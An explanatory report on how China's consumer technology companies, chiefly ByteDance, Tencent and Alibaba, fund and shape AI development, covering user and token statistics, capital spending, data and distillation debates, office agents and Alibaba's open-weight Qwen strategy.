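# How China's consumer technology industry affects the development of AI worldwide

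## China's consumer technology companies and the question about AI

China's consumer technology industry makes apps and online services for short video, shopping, messaging and food delivery, and devices such as phones, cars and drones. Its larger companies now also buy computing power on a large scale, train their own artificial intelligence models, and offer chatbots and assistants to hundreds of millions of customers.

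China's consumer technology industry could affect AI in the rest of the world by changing how fast the best models anywhere improve, or by changing what kinds of AI companies build and who uses them. People often confuse these effects, but evidence of one is little evidence of the other. If Tencent gave every user of its messaging app WeChat a competent assistant tomorrow, that would not improve the world's best model, but a billion people might start doing their shopping and paperwork through an AI.

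### The companies

ByteDance, in Beijing, created the short-video app TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and runs Doubao, China's most popular chatbot. Alibaba, in Hangzhou, built its business on online shopping, has a large cloud-computing business and develops the Qwen models. Tencent, in Shenzhen, owns WeChat, which people in China use to chat, pay for coffee, book tennis courts and deal with government offices. According to CNA's *Tencent built an empire on WeChat and gaming* (2026), WeChat, including its international version, has more than 1.4 billion monthly users, and games bring in about a third of Tencent's revenue. Meituan delivers meals and sells other local services.

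Other companies make devices. Xiaomi sells phones, household appliances and electric cars. It also trains AI models. According to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, one of them ranked third in a week of October 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Huawei makes phones, telecoms equipment and the Ascend chips, the best-known Chinese substitute for chips from the American company Nvidia. BYD makes electric cars, DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones, and Unitree makes four-legged and humanoid robots.

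Four start-ups came to AI without a large consumer business behind them. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and has a stock market listing in Hong Kong. MiniMax, in Shanghai, is the nearest of the four to a consumer company, with apps for AI companions and video. They make a useful comparison: where a start-up keeps up with the giants, a consumer business can't have been necessary for building a good model. (The comparison isn't clean, since Alibaba and Tencent have invested in several of them.)

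### How a model is trained and run

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion. In pre-training, the first stage, the model processes an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token, a unit about the size of a short word. After each batch of predictions, software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. In post-training, developers refine the model using worked examples, feedback and practice tasks. Some also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. Researchers measure training computation in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world at a given time, takes so many that thousands of specialised chips must run for weeks.

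Running the finished model also takes chips, because the computer works through the parameters again for each token of the answer. The cost of running a model therefore grows with use, unlike the cost of training it. Xinhua's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026) compares the data centres that do this work to power plants. These data centres take in electricity, chips, data and models and produce tokens, and the customer pays by the token. Agents, which use software to carry out tasks in several steps, use far more tokens than chatbots because at each step they look things up, reread the context, operate a tool and process the result.

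Training AI models and running them for users both require computing power, which China is short of. US export controls have restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese substitutes trail. Practitioners at Shanghai's AI conference in July described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Chinese companies therefore still train frontier models largely on Nvidia-class hardware, which they access through offshore partners, and adapting models to domestic chips takes engineers extra time. Consumer companies also have to divide their chips between answering free users' questions and training the next model, so a popular chatbot can slow the development of its successor.

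Anyone may download, run and modify the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, although the developer usually keeps the training data and code private. Users of a closed model have to send each request to servers that the developer chooses. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that control and some of the revenue, but other people can then run the model on their own chips, which probably has some appeal for a company that is short of them.

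### How many people use it, and how much

China had more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June 2026, over half its population. The count comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which publishes the country's standard internet statistics, and was reported in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The figure was 602 million six months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026). About 76 percent of users ask generative AI questions, 47.8 percent use it to make or edit images and video, and 32.5 percent use it for meeting minutes, work summaries or slides.

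Most of this use is light. In figures from the analytics firm QuestMobile that TechNode (2026) reported, people who used standalone AI apps spent 183 minutes a month on them, or about six minutes a day. (QuestMobile counts the assistants that phone makers build in separately.)

Comparisons of AI use in China and the United States are less reliable than they look. Georgetown Law's *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* cites a Microsoft estimate that 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in early 2026, ranking the country 21st in the world. The newsletter China Innovation Watch (2026) gives 54.6 percent for the United States and 42.8 percent for China at the end of 2025. The two US estimates are only a few months apart but differ by 23 points, more than the 12-point gap between the countries in the newsletter's comparison, so which country is ahead depends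 on the measure used.

Token counts have grown much faster than user counts. *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities* (Cheng, 2026) cites figures from China's National Data Administration showing that the daily count rose from 100 billion at the start of 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026. By June it had passed 500 trillion, according to *China accelerates rollout of 'token factories' to drive AI economy* (WAM, 2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, also estimated about 500 trillion for June, but described this as "nearly four times" the December level, which implies a December figure closer to 125 trillion than 100 trillion. The two bodies therefore count somewhat differently, and some of the increase between March and June may come from wider counting.

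Divided among 700 million users, 500 trillion tokens a day comes to roughly 700,000 per person, far more than anyone could read or type in six minutes. Most of the volume must come from agents, video generation and business software. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) notes that the figure measures the amount of processing, not the number of people. It is a decent gauge of demand for chips but a poor one of how many people AI reaches.

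### How a consumer industry could matter for AI

The most obvious way these companies affect AI is by funding it. *2026年1—5月份互联网和相关服务业运行情况* (2026), an official bulletin from the Operation Monitoring and Coordination Bureau, reports that China's internet sector had revenue of 874.9 billion yuan (about $130 billion) and profits of 79.9 billion from January to May 2026. The sector spent 48.2 billion yuan on research, up 15.3 percent from a year earlier, a faster rise than in revenue or profit. AI also receives money from investors, who put about 250 billion yuan into Chinese AI deals in the first half of 2026, already 182 percent of the total for all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026).

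Analysts disagree about how far Chinese demand can pay for better models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that large demand lets companies cut costs, fund research and justify bigger investments, and that no single Western market can match the demand in China. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the bank UBS in 2026 that China's leading labs invest far less than American ones, partly for lack of chips and wealth, but perhaps mostly because Chinese businesses are less willing to pay for AI. Prices are consistent with Ding's account. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) reported that, on a common basis, the average Chinese model service costs 13.46 yuan and typical new models overseas cost 117.8 yuan. At those prices, a Chinese seller needs almost nine times the volume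 to earn the same revenue. However, Chinese prices doubled within a year while use kept growing, so the gap may narrow.

China's consumer technology companies hold vast records of what people watch, buy and say. These records clearly help with recommending videos and probably with generating them, but it is doubtful that they make a model better at mathematics or programming, where much of the competition among leading AI developers takes place. The feedback a system gets while it works may be more valuable. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this "environment as data" in a speech covered by China Daily's *Data emerging as accelerator of AI, innovation, report says* (2026). Companies get a lot of this feedback when their agents book real trips or drive real cars.

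Companies with large existing audiences have had mixed success with AI so far, though an audience looks like their surest advantage. Tencent's WeChat has 1.4 billion users, but Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, had only about 50 million monthly users in June, compared with 382 million for Doubao. DeepSeek, which started with no audience, had 130 million in May. WeChat may become more of an advantage once AI agents carry out tasks for users, because it contains roughly 4 million mini programmes, small apps for shops and services that an assistant could operate.

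Consumer companies have also trained a large workforce. Chi Zhang, an Alibaba Cloud manager, attributed China's strength in AI applications to its many engineers and entrepreneurs, according to *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026), an article in a newspaper that Alibaba owns. Hardware makers contribute a supply chain that robot companies can use. More than 140 Chinese companies made complete humanoid robots in 2025, according to Global Times (2026), and they can buy many of their parts from the suppliers that serve phones and cars. MERICS (2026), a German research institute on China, cautions that they still depend on Western and Japanese firms for high-end components. The supply chain mainly affects the direction of AI development, because cheap motors and batteries make it easier to put AI into machines but don't help build chatbots.

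The size of China's consumer technology industry has given the Communist Party reason both to restrict it and to be lenient with it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides recent Chinese AI policy into periods. From 2020 to late 2022, the party reasserted control over technology companies. After that, it loosened restrictions to revive growth.

### The frontier and diffusion

A country can lead at the frontier, by having the labs with the most capable models, or in diffusion, by spreading AI furthest through its factories, offices and homes. Ding has long argued that diffusion decides who gains from a technology. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) criticised assessments of China's rise for dwelling on new inventions. His book on three industrial revolutions describes how Britain led early in steam power but lost its dominance to the United States and Germany,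 and how the United States later outpaced Japan by spreading computers through more of its economy. In his account, the deciding factor is a wide pool of competent engineers who can adjust an open model to an industry's data and show an ordinary firm where it would fit, which a few brilliant labs can't do for a whole economy.

By this standard Ding rates China poorly. In his essay for China Leadership Monitor, he describes an "AI implementation gap", citing the limited uptake of earlier information technology, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled practitioners. In the UBS interview he added that China is well behind in cloud computing and in digitising business records, and that the United States has "a much larger margin to fail".

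Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard share Ding's premise but are much more impressed by China. In an April 2026 working paper, summarised in HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, they describe the country's strategy as "diffusion-forward", which prioritises putting AI to work across the physical economy, where China already has scale. The central government sets targets and local governments turn them into mandates. More than 2,000 state-backed funds buy stakes in companies, and large manufacturers agree to try the products. The city of Liuzhou, for example, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH, whose plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 humanoid in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. Chen and Rithmire also list weaknesses, including strained public finances, youth unemployment and the concentration of AI in Beijing and Shanghai.

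Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different firms. Ding is concerned with small companies in county towns, while Chen and Rithmire study manufacturers backed by city governments. National adoption figures don't settle it. CNNIC found that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers used AI, while the research firm IDC, as cited by China Innovation Watch, reported that industrial use rose from 9.6 to 47.5 percent in a single year. Ding regards such survey answers as close to meaningless, and so large a share of industry is unlikely to have changed how it works in twelve months.

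China also hasn't given up on the frontier. In a discussion that Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* transcribes, the scholar Gong Ke described the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 as not mentioning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and as more concerned with adoption. But ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* counts Z.ai, other start-ups and members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among those who name AGI as their goal. In Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen argues that a good model doesn't spread by itself, but he also calls frontier breakthroughs "arguably the most important upstream variable" and expects frontier progress and adoption to reinforce each other.

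Consumer apps have a modest place in China's AI plans. The AI Plus initiative targets 70 percent adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to CNAS's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026). The HBS AI Institute's summary describes the state as steering AI towards industry and away from "mere consumer entertainment". Robotics took 38.2 percent of Chinese AI venture capital in 2025. Yet the companies with the most users and much of the cash still make their money from entertainment, shopping and chat.

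## ByteDance: app profits and users turned into AI models

### From short videos to a chatbot

ByteDance earns its money by keeping people watching short videos and selling advertising and goods alongside them. Its recommendation software records how each person behaves in the app and predicts what will hold their attention next. Zhang Yiming started the company fourteen years ago with about a dozen people in a Beijing flat. It launched Douyin in 2016 and TikTok a year later. By 2023 ByteDance was more profitable than Alibaba or Tencent, according to Exame's *Na China sem ChatGPT e Claude* (2026), a Brazilian retelling of a Financial Times profile.

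ByteDance's revenue reached $120 billion in the first half of 2026, about 30 percent more than a year earlier, and its net profit was about $20 billion, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). Profit fell by a single-digit percentage despite the higher revenue, a drop that The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* attributes to AI spending. ByteDance is not publicly listed, so such figures come from people who have seen its accounts, and they don't always agree. Bloomberg's sources put its 2025 profit at roughly $50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026). According to Exame, the Financial Times reported that net profit fell by more than 70 percent that year, which the company attributed mainly to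 accounting adjustments linked to its AI investments. The $50 billion figure probably excludes those adjustments.

In the summer of 2023, a few dozen ByteDance employees in Shanghai began building Doubao, a chatbot for a mass audience. It had 382 million monthly users by June 2026 and more than 200 million daily users by September, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). ByteDance advertises its newer products on Douyin, which helped Doubao grow. Tencent's Yuanbao stayed far smaller despite WeChat's audience, perhaps because Tencent has more to lose. Rui Ma, who founded the analysis platform Tech Buzz China, told CNA that a mistake in WeChat, which holds people's payment details and private conversations, could have serious consequences. Tencent did not launch Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat, until June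 2026 and was still widening the test in November.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model and quickly overtook Doubao in daily users. A former Doubao employee told the Financial Times that his team had built an attractive product with many features, while DeepSeek had a dull web page and a smarter model. The next month ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior scientist at Google DeepMind, to run Seed, the team that builds its models. Seed has since grown to about 2,000 people. It reports directly to Zhang and the chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐* (2026).

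ByteDance is interested in frontier AI partly because it wants to keep its users, who came for a free chatbot and many of whom left for a better one within days.

### How much the app companies invest

Late in 2025 ByteDance drew up a preliminary plan to spend 160 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026. By May it had raised the figure to more than 200 billion yuan, about $30 billion, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). One of Feng's sources attributed the increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and the rising price of memory chips, so not all of the extra money will buy more equipment.

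Later that month Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was discussing a much larger budget of as much as $70 billion for 2026, up from about $25 billion in 2025, and perhaps $100 billion for 2027 if business went well. Bloomberg's sources called these figures preliminary and said that ByteDance revises them at least every quarter. In November, City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* (2026) also gave $70 billion, but as the total for three years. That would be about $23 billion a year, which is less than ByteDance reportedly spent in 2025 and hard to reconcile with everything else known about the company. The budget of 200 billion yuan is the safest figure for 2026, and $70 billion looks like the top of the range.

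Tencent and Alibaba publish their accounts, which show the strain more clearly. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent had revenue of 207.3 billion yuan and capital spending of 81.4 billion, more than it spent in the whole of 2025. Alibaba had revenue of 271.5 billion and capital spending of 50.5 billion. Both had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more cash on operations and investment than they took in. Their figures come from City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from them. ByteDance's row uses twice its first-half revenue as a rough estimate for the full year.

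| Company | Period | Revenue | Capital spending | Share of revenue | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Third quarter 2026 | 207.3bn yuan | 81.4bn yuan | 39.3% | about −69bn yuan |
| Alibaba | Third quarter 2026 | 271.5bn yuan | 50.5bn yuan | 18.6% | −34.5bn yuan |
| ByteDance | 2026, planned | about $240bn | $30bn to $70bn | about 12% to 29% | not public |

Figures from a single quarter can mislead. Tencent's spending rose 54 percent from the previous quarter, while Alibaba's fell from 67.7 billion yuan. Tencent's cash flow also makes its underlying business look weaker than it is, because the company paid in advance for a great deal of computing power. Without those prepayments, its free cash flow would have been a positive 16.9 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). That implies about 86 billion yuan of prepayments,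 which Tencent books under operations rather than as capital spending. Tencent therefore probably committed well over 39 percent of its revenue to computing that quarter.

City News Service estimates that Google also put roughly 40 percent of its quarterly revenue into AI infrastructure, a share similar to Tencent's. But Tencent has much less to spend. It invested about $12 billion in its record quarter, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest up to $725 billion in 2026, or about $181 billion each. Ke Yan, a technology analyst at DZT Research in Singapore, told Bloomberg that the gap is narrower than it looks because data centres cost less to build in China. Even at half the cost, ByteDance's $30 billion would buy only a third of what the average American company in that group plans.

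Tencent told investors that spending would stay near its peak through 2027 and decline in 2028, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026). Its president, Martin Lau, said nobody knew when AI products would turn a profit. Alibaba expects positive free cash flow only in the second half of 2028, according to the German investor article *Alibaba-Aktie* (2026), but it has $32.9 billion in net cash to draw on until then.

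A company with cash to spare can pay for engineers, electricity and data centres, but it can't necessarily buy the chips that American rivals train on. Tencent also said its next model would take longer to train because new American restrictions had reduced the supply of advanced chips it could access, even abroad. Reuters reported in December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had since moved part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives.

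### Did consumer data give China an advantage?

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture investor who once ran Google's business in China, made the best-known version of the argument about data in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He believed that the great discovery, deep learning, had already been made, and that the remaining work was mostly applying it, where a competent engineer with a lot of data would beat a brilliant one with less. China had more internet users than any other country, and their phones recorded payments, meal deliveries and bicycle rides as well as clicks. Lee compared China's position in data to Saudi Arabia's in oil.

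He also made rough forecasts for 2023, five years ahead. China would lead the United States by 60 to 40 in AI for consumer internet services and by 80 to 20 in systems that see and hear, such as face recognition. The United States would still lead by 70 to 30 in AI for business, and the two would be even in autonomous machines. These were impressions that nobody can score exactly. The business forecast has held up well, since Jeffrey Ding and others still describe China as far behind in digitising company records. TikTok's worldwide success fits the consumer internet forecast, at least for recommendation.

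Lee's forecast did not account for language models, which came to dominate the field. These models learn mainly from text, and the companies that pulled ahead did so with computing power and new research.

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, disputes the data argument in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Pre-training draws on a finite pool of public web pages, and Chinese accounts for only about 1.1 percent of web content. Much of what Chinese people write is inside apps such as WeChat and the lifestyle app Rednote, which block outside crawlers, and the companies have little reason to share data with each other. Chinese and American labs therefore pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. The owner of a closed app can still use the data inside it, so this point is weaker against an advantage for Tencent or ByteDance than against one for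 China as a whole.

Qian also argues that progress increasingly comes from post-training. She cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67 to 7 percent. Post-training needs expert examples and well-designed practice tasks, and raw records of consumer behaviour don't easily turn into either. She says China's industry for producing such material is at a very early stage compared with the American one.

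ByteDance has more reason than almost any company to believe in the data advantage, yet its leaders say it is short of data. At a recent meeting of the whole AI staff, Zhang said that ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would catch up with the frontier in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. He also said that the data set for pre-training Seed's language models was several orders of magnitude smaller than those of leading rivals, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 杨's *张一鸣：字节有能力与 Anthropic 和 OpenAI 竞争，但追平前沿最早要到 2029 年* (2026). According to the Chinese outlet The Paper, whose account appears in 第一财经's *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026), Zhang said only that the data set was still smaller and that this was the problem most in need of attention.

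Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at ByteDance, said in a speech on 3 December 2026 that industry guesses put the frontier labs' pre-training data near "200T", presumably 200 trillion tokens, and said this was several times what Chinese companies have. *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) reproduces the speech in full. Zhu's version is much easier to believe than Bloomberg's. Two orders of magnitude below 200 trillion would be 2 trillion tokens, and Meta reported using over 15 trillion for its Llama 3 models in 2024. ByteDance is unlikely to have trained on so much less than that.

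Zhu added that at least half of the frontier labs' data may be synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it. To keep 100 trillion good tokens, a lab might have to generate 1,000 trillion and discard the rest. It is unclear how much of the data gap comes from a lack of compute, because 1,000 trillion tokens is less than six days of ordinary traffic for ByteDance's Doubao models. They were processing 180 trillion tokens a day by June 2026, according to 世界新聞網's *反擊美相關指控 張一鳴：字節跳動內部拒絕AI模型蒸餾*, though such counts normally include text that the model reads, which takes less compute to process than text it writes. Quality is probably the harder problem. Zhu stressed that the reasoning in synthetic data has to be dense and sound, and a lab with a weaker model generates weaker reasoning.

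He also admitted, almost in passing, that the frontier labs get more high-value data back from their users, which is more damaging to the data thesis. ByteDance serves over 200 million people a day, yet it thinks its American rivals learn more from their users. This is probably because the rivals have more programmers and other professionals among their customers. When a programmer runs a model's code and it fails, the model's developer gets a much clearer and more useful signal than when someone asks for a noodle recipe and closes the app.

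### Why ByteDance refuses to distil

A lab that lags behind could catch up faster by distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, but ByteDance forbids its staff to distill rivals' models. The ban dates to 2023, and ByteDance has had at least three major internal debates about lifting it, according to Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*. According to 世界新聞網, staff reopened the debate whenever another Chinese company released a strong open model, and ByteDance monitors calls to other companies' models to enforce the ban. Employees told The Information that the ban was one reason ByteDance's language models trailed those of other Chinese labs.

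In his speech Zhu conceded that distillation would be the easiest way to release a fairly strong model within months, but he gave two reasons against it. Developers learn from a stronger model by copying its written reasoning, and he expects that reasoning to become less readable, and so less worth copying, as models do more of their thinking in internal numbers instead of words. More important, in his view, distillation hides mistakes. If a team adds a few trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data in post-training, the model improves quickly, but nobody can tell afterwards whether the pre-training was any good, so the team never learns which of its own methods work. Zhang made a similar case to Seed's researchers in the summer, telling them to accept short-term losses and not to use other people's output for a place on the rankings, according to Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff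 to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*.

The ban on distillation is also convenient while Washington accuses Chinese developers of distilling American models and threatens them with sanctions. If the ban really goes back to 2023, though, it predates that dispute by years. Zhu acknowledged the risk that if ByteDance's own technology falls behind, the company could end up in a very passive position or suffer badly, according to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026).

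The ban makes it easier to judge what consumer profits can do for AI. ByteDance doesn't distil other companies' models, and Zhu said it has not invested in any other company that builds general models because it wants to concentrate its resources on one very large model of its own. The quality of Seed's models therefore depends more directly on ByteDance's own money, people and data than it would at a company that borrows from stronger rivals.

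### From free chat to office agents

During the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026, the three companies were still spending money to attract users. Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan in cash through Yuanbao, and Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan on free food, shopping and entertainment for users of its Qwen app. ByteDance's Doubao became the exclusive AI partner of the state broadcaster's holiday gala, the country's biggest television event. Daily users peaked at 145 million for Doubao, 73.5 million for Qwen and 40.5 million for Yuanbao, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026), and the apps fell quickly in the download rankings afterwards. Doubao recovered and went well past its holiday peak, but many of the people who had joined the other two for the giveaways presumably left.

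Yicai Global also explains why the business model behind mobile apps doesn't suit chatbots. Serving one more person on a mobile app costs almost nothing, so a company could spend heavily to attract users and earn the money back from advertising. A chatbot's costs grow with use, and one user's conversation does little to improve the service for others, whereas a messaging app becomes more useful with every friend who joins. A chatbot is also a poor place to advertise if the typical visit lasts a few minutes. Subscriptions are the obvious alternative, and ByteDance was preparing one for Doubao in May, although people in China dislike paying for online services.

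In the first quarter of 2026, Tencent's adjusted operating profit rose by 9 percent to 75.6 billion yuan. Without five new AI products, including Yuanbao, it would have risen by 17 percent to 84.4 billion. Alibaba's AI Labs division lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, so it spent about 3.4 yuan for each yuan it took in. 世界新聞網 reported in the summer that ByteDance's model business brings in an estimated $4 billion a year. That is a large sum for a Chinese AI company but less than 2 percent of ByteDance's revenue.

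ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have all turned towards people who use AI at work. On 25 August ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an agent for its workplace software Lark (Feishu in China) that breaks a job into steps and, with permission, uses different programs on the user's computer. It is folding its coding tool and its platform for building agents into the same product family. Alibaba merged several of its tools into Qwen Office, and Tencent put a remote-control agent under the same management as WorkBuddy, its workplace agent. In September ByteDance roughly halved a team of about 50 people who worked on Doubao's general chat, and moved some of them to Feishu and to the group that looks for ways to make money from Doubao.

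WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent, grew fastest. In November Tencent reported that it had more than 10 million daily users and processed over 100 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 10 million per user. Dividing all the tokens that ByteDance's models processed daily in June among Doubao's 200 million daily users gives 900,000 each, and the true figure must be far lower because the total includes business customers. An office agent user therefore needs at least ten times as much computing as a chatbot user, and probably much more. Tencent calls WorkBuddy China's most-used AI product based on token use, though it has only a twentieth as many daily users as Doubao.

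Office users are also expensive to serve, so the change makes sense only if employers pay. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist of the business software company AInnovation, told Yicai that agents in the United States take over from people in operating software that companies already subscribe to, while Chinese companies are not yet used to subscribing. So far the revenue has come mostly through cloud computing. Tencent's cloud revenue rose by 35 percent in the third quarter, and WorkBuddy was one of the main causes. Alibaba (2026) reported growth of 53 percent in its cloud division. Ma expects strong competition, because each of these companies already has a workplace platform and the one with the winning agent may also win the rest of the workplace software market.

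The turn could also partly fix the weakness in the companies' data, because office agents get feedback from real work, and Zhu thinks the American labs have more of that feedback. If Chinese consumer companies close part of the gap, the useful data may well come from their new business customers, with very little from the hundreds of millions of consumers who generated their profits.

ByteDance is still developing consumer products. In November it was weeks away from releasing a personal agent with the working name Spell, meant to compete with Meta's Muse. The team behind Doubao's phone assistant helped build Spell.

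### Users and cash, but no place at the frontier

More Chinese consumer companies keep starting to build their own language models from scratch. Juro Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares Xiaomi, Meituan and miHoYo, which makes the game Genshin Impact, to Apple, DoorDash and Epic Games. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, which tied it with DeepSeek's V4-Pro as the largest Chinese model until Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to Reuters' *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (2026). Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models openly in September.

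Profits from food delivery or phones, then, are enough to train a very large model, but not necessarily one of the best. Bloomberg wrote in September, in The Straits Times' *ByteDance founder joins AI elite in race to perfect world models* (2026), that ByteDance lagged Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. DeepSeek and Moonshot had little or no consumer business when they started. Zhang Chi, a researcher at Seed until 2026 who now teaches at Peking University, told the interviewer Chang Che that he thinks the gap with the American frontier labs is growing.

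However, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that in March ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 trailed the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, by only 39 points, or 2.7 percent, according to CryptoRank's *ByteDance's Dola-Seed nearly erases Claude's lead* (2026). The score comes from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. A company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users ought to be good at pleasing ordinary people in a short exchange, but the score is weak evidence of how well its model handles long programming jobs or research. Zhang and Zhu, who see the internal tests, don't claim to be close.

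Video is the exception, and ByteDance's clearest success there is Seedance, a video generator that independent film studios and creators have taken up widely. The consumer business suits this technology. ByteDance owns one of the world's largest collections of short video, although outsiders can only guess how much of it went into Seedance. It can also add each new version to CapCut, its editing app, where people already make videos. Lee's argument holds up best for video, where the data from the app resembles what the model has to produce. Zhang is trying to extend the lead to models that generate interactive three-dimensional scenes in real time, which could eventually help to train robots and self-driving cars.

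ByteDance's money has also helped other developers. Seed published VeRL, free software that makes better use of chips when a model learns from practice tasks, and by Zhu's account it has become one of the main open tools for that work. In 2024 Seed's researchers proposed Hyper-Connections, a design that passes information between a model's layers along several parallel streams instead of the standard single one. One type of model learned 1.8 times as fast with it. DeepSeek developed the idea further and used it in V4. Seed's language models are almost all closed, so these tools and designs have probably contributed more to AI outside China than the models have.

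Above all, ByteDance's apps give it time to develop AI models. It can lose money on models for years as long as people keep watching videos, while the start-ups MiniMax and Z.ai depend on investors, and their shares had dropped to about a tenth of their peak by November. The Financial Times reported in August that ByteDance was training a model of up to 10 trillion parameters. Outside estimates put Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 8 trillion. Pre-training usually takes three to six months, so ByteDance's model could be ready for post-training by early 2027.

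## Alibaba's Qwen and the spread of Chinese open-weight models

ByteDance keeps almost all of its language models closed, while Alibaba has given away many of its models for years. In 2024 Alibaba published the weights of more than 100 models from a single generation, Qwen 2.5, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). Qwen is now the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world, according to *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* (The Straits Times).

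### How a free model can pay

Alibaba hopes to earn its money back through its cloud division, which rents out computers. A free model still needs chips to run on, and many businesses would rather rent them than buy them. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from an Indian think tank, quotes Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, as saying that open models create demand for AI in general, and with it demand for computing.

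An example with invented numbers shows when Alibaba can earn more by publishing a model's weights than by keeping the model closed. Suppose a business pays Alibaba $8,000 a year to rent the chips that run the model, and $2,000 of that is profit. If the model is closed, Alibaba can charge another $4,000 for using it, and 1,000 businesses sign up, so it earns $6 million. If Alibaba publishes the weights, it loses the extra $4,000, but the model is now cheaper and easier to adapt, so 10,000 businesses use it. Some run it on their own machines and others rent from Amazon. Alibaba still earns $6 million if 3,000 of them choose its cloud, and $8 million if 4,000 do. Training costs the same either way.

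A start-up without a cloud business earns nothing when users of its models rent chips from another company. Tsai said in Dubai in 2026 that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open source, while Alibaba and Google can make it elsewhere in the AI supply chain.

Alibaba's financial results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Its AI products brought in 17.92 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, the thirteenth quarter in a row in which that revenue at least doubled year on year, according to Global Times. But the figure includes revenue from customers of Alibaba's closed models, and Tencent's cloud also grew fast that quarter even though its open models are much less popular than Qwen. Much of Alibaba's growth probably comes from general demand for AI.

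The plan also loses revenue to other companies, which can rent out chips to run a free model too. In early November, Z.ai's GLM models accounted for more than 60 percent of the open-weight tokens on Databricks, an American data platform. A permissive licence doesn't require Databricks to share the revenue from those tokens with Z.ai.

### Other explanations

Low costs explain how a company can afford to give a model away, but not why it wouldn't sell the model instead. Developing a model can also cost far more than the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for training R1. That figure covers only the last stage, in which DeepSeek improved a model it already had. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026. The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, found that final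 runs took a minority of research computing at both MiniMax and Z.ai.

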